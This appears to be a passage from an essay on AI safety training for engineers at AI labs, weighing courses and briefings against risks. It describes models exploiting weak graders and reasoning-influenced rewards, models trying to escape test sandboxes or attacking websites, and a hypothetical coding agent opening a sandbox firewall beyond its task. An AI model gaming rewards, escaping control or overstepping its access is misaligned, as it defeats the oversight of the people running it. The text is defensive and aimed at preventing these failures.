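| Review the environment | The reviewer | What the scan compares, and that a summary can pass on what it leaves out |
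| Test the grader | The reviewer or a researcher | At which point to change the reasoning |
| Stop training, if it has begun | The person in charge of the run | Why the fault justifies the delay |

Once the scan is in place, the engineer has the first chance to prevent the problem, and probably the easiest. If she knows why people read chains of thought, she can give the summariser only the model's actions and its finished work. The grader could still punish real cheating, such as opening a later version of the code, because that is an action. Even if she isn't certain that her first design was harmful, it would be enough to ask the people who maintain the scan whether it covers summaries.

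If she doesn't ask, the reviewer has to notice. A reviewer who treats a clean scan as proof will approve the environment. One who knows how the scan works will want a test, and the obvious one is to change the chain of thought in a finished attempt and grade it again. But if the tester reuses the saved summary, the grader receives the same input as before and the environment looks safe, so the tester has to produce a new summary from the changed reasoning.

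A safe default could have caught the problem sooner. The training system could have withheld the chain of thought from every program that affects the reward, including summarisers, unless someone granted access. The engineer would then have received an error message and asked for permission. She wouldn't have needed to know about the danger, but the person handling her request would have. To someone who knew only that the summariser works better with the full record, granting access would seem like an obvious favour to a colleague.

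Once someone has found the fault, the company can improve the scan by tracking where each piece of a grader's input came from, as well as its content. That should catch other summaries and translations of the reasoning, and scores calculated from it. It won't catch a change in the chain of thought that involves no forbidden input, such as habits spreading to it from the model's answers. Somebody has to remember what the scan was meant to protect in order to catch that kind of change.

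## How much should an engineer learn, and when?

A colleague could explain in ten minutes why a model's reasoning must not affect its reward, even through a summary. The available courses take from two hours to five weeks of full-time study and cover much more, so an engineer has to decide which parts she needs and when.

### What the courses teach

The quickest option is *The Future of AI*, a two-hour online introduction from BlueDot Impact that people work through alone. People who want to work in AI safety usually start with BlueDot's *AGI Strategy*, which is free and takes 25 hours over five days or five weeks, though BlueDot has also advertised it as a 30-hour course. Each unit has three hours of reading and writing and a two-hour online discussion with about eight other people. The course is mostly about risk, and its syllabus covers what drives AI progress, how that progress could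 lead to harms such as a pandemic or the collapse of critical infrastructure, and how several layers of defence might prevent them.

BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* course is also free and takes 30 hours. It surveys the main techniques for making models safer, including evaluations and ways to control a model that may be unsafe. The only prerequisite is a basic idea of how companies train language models, which BlueDot teaches in a two-hour course.

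ARENA, a five-week bootcamp in London, mainly teaches technique. Participants build neural networks, study the inner workings of language models, write reinforcement learning algorithms and design evaluations. In *How to work through the ARENA program on your own*, a graduate describes six or seven hours of programming a day, which comes to roughly 150 to 175 hours in total. The graduate wrote in mid-2025 that the curriculum had almost nothing on how to align AI systems, but ARENA has since added material on alignment and on controlling unsafe models. Participants in summer 2026 estimated that learning the whole curriculum on their own would have taken them almost ten weeks. People with full-time jobs in the Asia-Pacific region can instead join TARA, which teaches the curriculum in weekly sessions on 14 Saturdays.

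80,000 Hours suggests courses from BlueDot, ARENA and the Center for AI Safety, its own introduction to AI risk, Rob Miles's YouTube videos and a research podcast called AXRP. It recommends ARENA as a foundation for empirical safety research and engineering, but doesn't say how long any of these resources take. It says that learning about safety techniques is generally more useful to research leads and theorists than to other people.

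### Whether the courses work

Most of the evidence comes from participants' opinions of their own progress. At ARENA's summer programme, 26 people rated their skill in reinforcement learning at 3.0 out of 10 on average before the course and 6.0 afterwards. Their average self-rating in evaluations rose from 3.7 to 7.3. Six participants had safety jobs lined up by the end, but all six had received their offers before the course began.

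BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* offers slightly more evidence, because it draws on participants' online profiles as well as surveys. Of the 342 people BlueDot accepted, 18 were already working on AI safety when they applied, and 123 were doing so about two years later. But 85 of the 105 newcomers had said in their applications that they wanted to work in the field. BlueDot believes, based on the other 20's earlier plans and survey answers, that most of them would not have entered the field without the course.

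An audit of 17 training programmes, *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, found that none had published a comparison group or followed up the applicants it rejected. ARENA received 571 applications for about 30 places, so it could fill some places by lottery among equally promising candidates and compare how those who got in and those who didn't fared afterwards. That comparison would mainly measure careers, not whether people who took the course were better at noticing a faulty grader.

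### Three engineers

The table shows what three engineers might need to know, based on the incidents and errors of 2026. The first runs computing clusters, the second builds training environments, and the third secures a sandbox for testing models.

| Engineer | Facts about risk that affect her decisions | What she can learn on the job | What she should know before her first unsupervised change |
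|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters | Attackers want to steal model weights; models may misuse any access they find; a monitor may end a run on purpose | How to schedule work, and what researchers need most urgently | Which accounts can copy the weights, and which runs she must not restart |
| Training environments | Models exploit weak graders, and the habit may spread; a chain of thought that affects the reward becomes weaker evidence | The company's tools, the subject of each task, and how models have cheated before | Everything the grader reads, including through other programs, and how to check high-scoring attempts for cheating |
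| Test sandbox | A model may spend days trying to get out; a permitted service may have its own internet connection; a better model may defeat old precautions | Which tools researchers want, and how the company keeps its logs | How to test the sandbox from inside, where each connection leads, and who can stop a run |

The cluster engineer can pick up the most as she goes. BlueDot Impact tells software engineers that asking researchers good questions will usually get them the context they need. One job it suggests is making evaluations more reliable, for instance by automatically retrying failed samples. Suppose the cluster engineer writes a program that restarts any run that ends early. If a monitor ended a run because the model was attacking a real website, her program will give the model another chance to attack it. A researcher could have warned her, but only if she had thought to ask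 why runs end early.

The engineer who builds training environments needs some machine learning too. ARENA's participants estimated that reinforcement learning would take 3.3 weeks to learn alone, longer than any other part of the course. But much of that time would go on writing algorithms, which she doesn't need to do to understand how a bad reward leads to bad behaviour. An afternoon with a colleague and some real examples of cheating would probably cover what she needs for her first environment.

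The sandbox engineer has the least room to learn from mistakes, because a mistake may affect strangers before anyone at the company notices it. Before she changes any setting alone, she should understand that the model itself may be the intruder, even if she has years of experience in security. Reading the incident reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI would prepare her better than the first week of a general course.

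For all three, an employer could cover the last column in a briefing of about two hours, followed by supervised work. A longer course would probably be more useful a few months later, when an engineer knows the systems well enough to see how the material applies.

### When 30 hours of study pay for themselves

Whether the longer course is worth it depends on how much harm an engineer could do and how likely the course is to change her decisions. All the numbers below are invented. Suppose an hour of an engineer's time costs $150, so a 30-hour course costs $4,500. Let p be the chance that she would make a serious error in the next three years without the course, H the cost of that error, and q the chance that the course would prevent it. The course pays for itself if

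p × H × q > $4,500

The table adds a fourth engineer, who only builds dashboards for displaying results.

| Engineer | Chance of a serious error (p) | Cost of the error (H) | Expected cost (p × H) | Course pays if it prevents more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboards | 10% | $20,000 | $2,000 | Never pays |
| Clusters | 10% | $1 million | $100,000 | 4.5% of such errors |
| Training environments | 20% | $2 million | $400,000 | 1.1% |
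| Test sandbox | 10% | $10 million | $1 million | 0.45% |

The course would use more resources than it could save by preventing the dashboard engineer's errors. It would be worthwhile for the sandbox engineer if it prevented at least about one in 220 of her errors. But if it never changed her decisions, it would have no value by this measure, however much harm she could do.

The long course is harder to justify for engineers who have already had a short briefing. Suppose the two-hour briefing, which costs $300, prevents 4% of these errors, and adding the course raises this to 5%. The extra percentage point is worth $1,000 for the cluster engineer, $4,000 for the builder of training environments and $10,000 for the sandbox engineer. In that case, all three engineers should get the briefing, but only the sandbox engineer's employer should also pay for the course.

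A company that counts only its own losses will set H too low, because strangers bear part of the cost when a model breaks into their computers. The calculation also leaves out false alarms and catastrophes. If the course makes an engineer stop harmless runs, the company should subtract the cost of those delays. Someone who thinks a sandbox error could contribute to a catastrophe might set H at a trillion dollars, which would justify almost any course with the slightest chance of helping. The answer then depends almost entirely on a guess about H, so the formula is more useful for comparing ordinary errors.

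### When an engineer starts choosing projects

An engineer can begin contributing to research by working on a question that someone else has already decided matters. BlueDot suggests testing whether a safety technique that works on one company's model also works on another's, or repeating a published study with one change.

Suppose she later has three months to work on whatever she likes. She could make the company's evaluations run twice as fast, or find out whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Researchers will ask her for the faster system, because they wait for results every day. Perhaps nobody will ask for the second project, even if it would show that those results are misleading. To see why the second project might matter more, she has to know what the evaluations are for and how a model could defeat them.

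Three months is about 500 working hours, so a 30-hour course takes 6% as much time as the project. If a useless project wastes the whole three months, the course saves more time than it takes, on average, when it raises her chance of choosing a useful one by more than six percentage points, say from 50% to 57%. If she chooses five such projects after the course, an improvement of just over one point in each is enough. Those numbers are invented too, but they show why study can be worthwhile for someone who chooses projects, even if she could never cause an expensive accident.

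An introductory course won't be enough for long. Because people in the field disagree strongly about which approaches will work, 80,000 Hours advises researchers to be uncertain about their own plans. For people entering theoretical research, it suggests reading about one topic for perhaps 10 to 100 hours, then spending the same amount of time trying to come up with new ideas. Someone who directs engineering projects may need less theory, but she will have to read the work her projects build on and criticism of it.

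### When AI writes most of the code

Engineers at some companies now write little of their code by hand. Anthropic's finance chief says AI writes more than 90% of the company's code (Thubron, *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI*). In April 2026, Google put the AI-generated share of its new code at 75%, up from 25% in October 2024, and it says human developers review that code (The Decoder). Both companies reported their own figures, and companies count differently. In a survey of 1,149 technology professionals, respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025 (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026).

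More of an engineer's work now consists of checking. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers made more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The agents may have written worse code, or reviewers may have trusted the agents' code less.

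Reviewers also seem unsure of what they are approving. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and only 14% said their organisations had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing them. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it had an interest in showing that review is a problem (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). Neither study looked at AI safety work in particular.

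Suppose the sandbox engineer asks a coding agent to fix a package that won't install. The agent finds that the firewall is blocking an address and adds it to the approved list. The package now installs and every test passes. But the service at that address will fetch any web page on request, so models in the sandbox can reach the internet. If the engineer had edited the list herself, she might have stopped to ask what the address was, but the agent's change is one of hundreds of lines she has to approve that day.

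She could have prevented this by telling the agent not to change the firewall, but thinking of that instruction would have required the same knowledge as noticing the fault. Harjot Gill, who runs the company that sponsored the survey, told Kerner that expensive engineering time used to force companies to choose carefully what to build, and that review is now the only check left. If he is right, reviewers also have to ask whether the thing should have been built.

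The opposing view is that AI will soon review better than people do. An automated reviewer can read every line without getting tired. A company could tell it once to flag any new address on a sandbox's approved list, and no engineer would have to remember that hazard. This is probably right for hazards that people already understand, which is a reason not to spend much time memorising them.

Code review is less convincing when the same agent writes and reviews the code. In a survey that Kerner reported, 47% of respondents said this happens at their organisations. An agent that added the address without flagging a problem may not flag one during review either. A different model might flag the address, and a simple program that compares the old list with the new one certainly would, but someone would first have to think of writing it.

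Automation also increases the number of changes each engineer is responsible for. If agents let an engineer approve ten times as many changes, and automated review catches nine in ten of the dangerous ones, she still faces as many dangerous changes as before. Those will also tend to be harder to recognise, because automated review will have removed the ones that somebody knew to look for.
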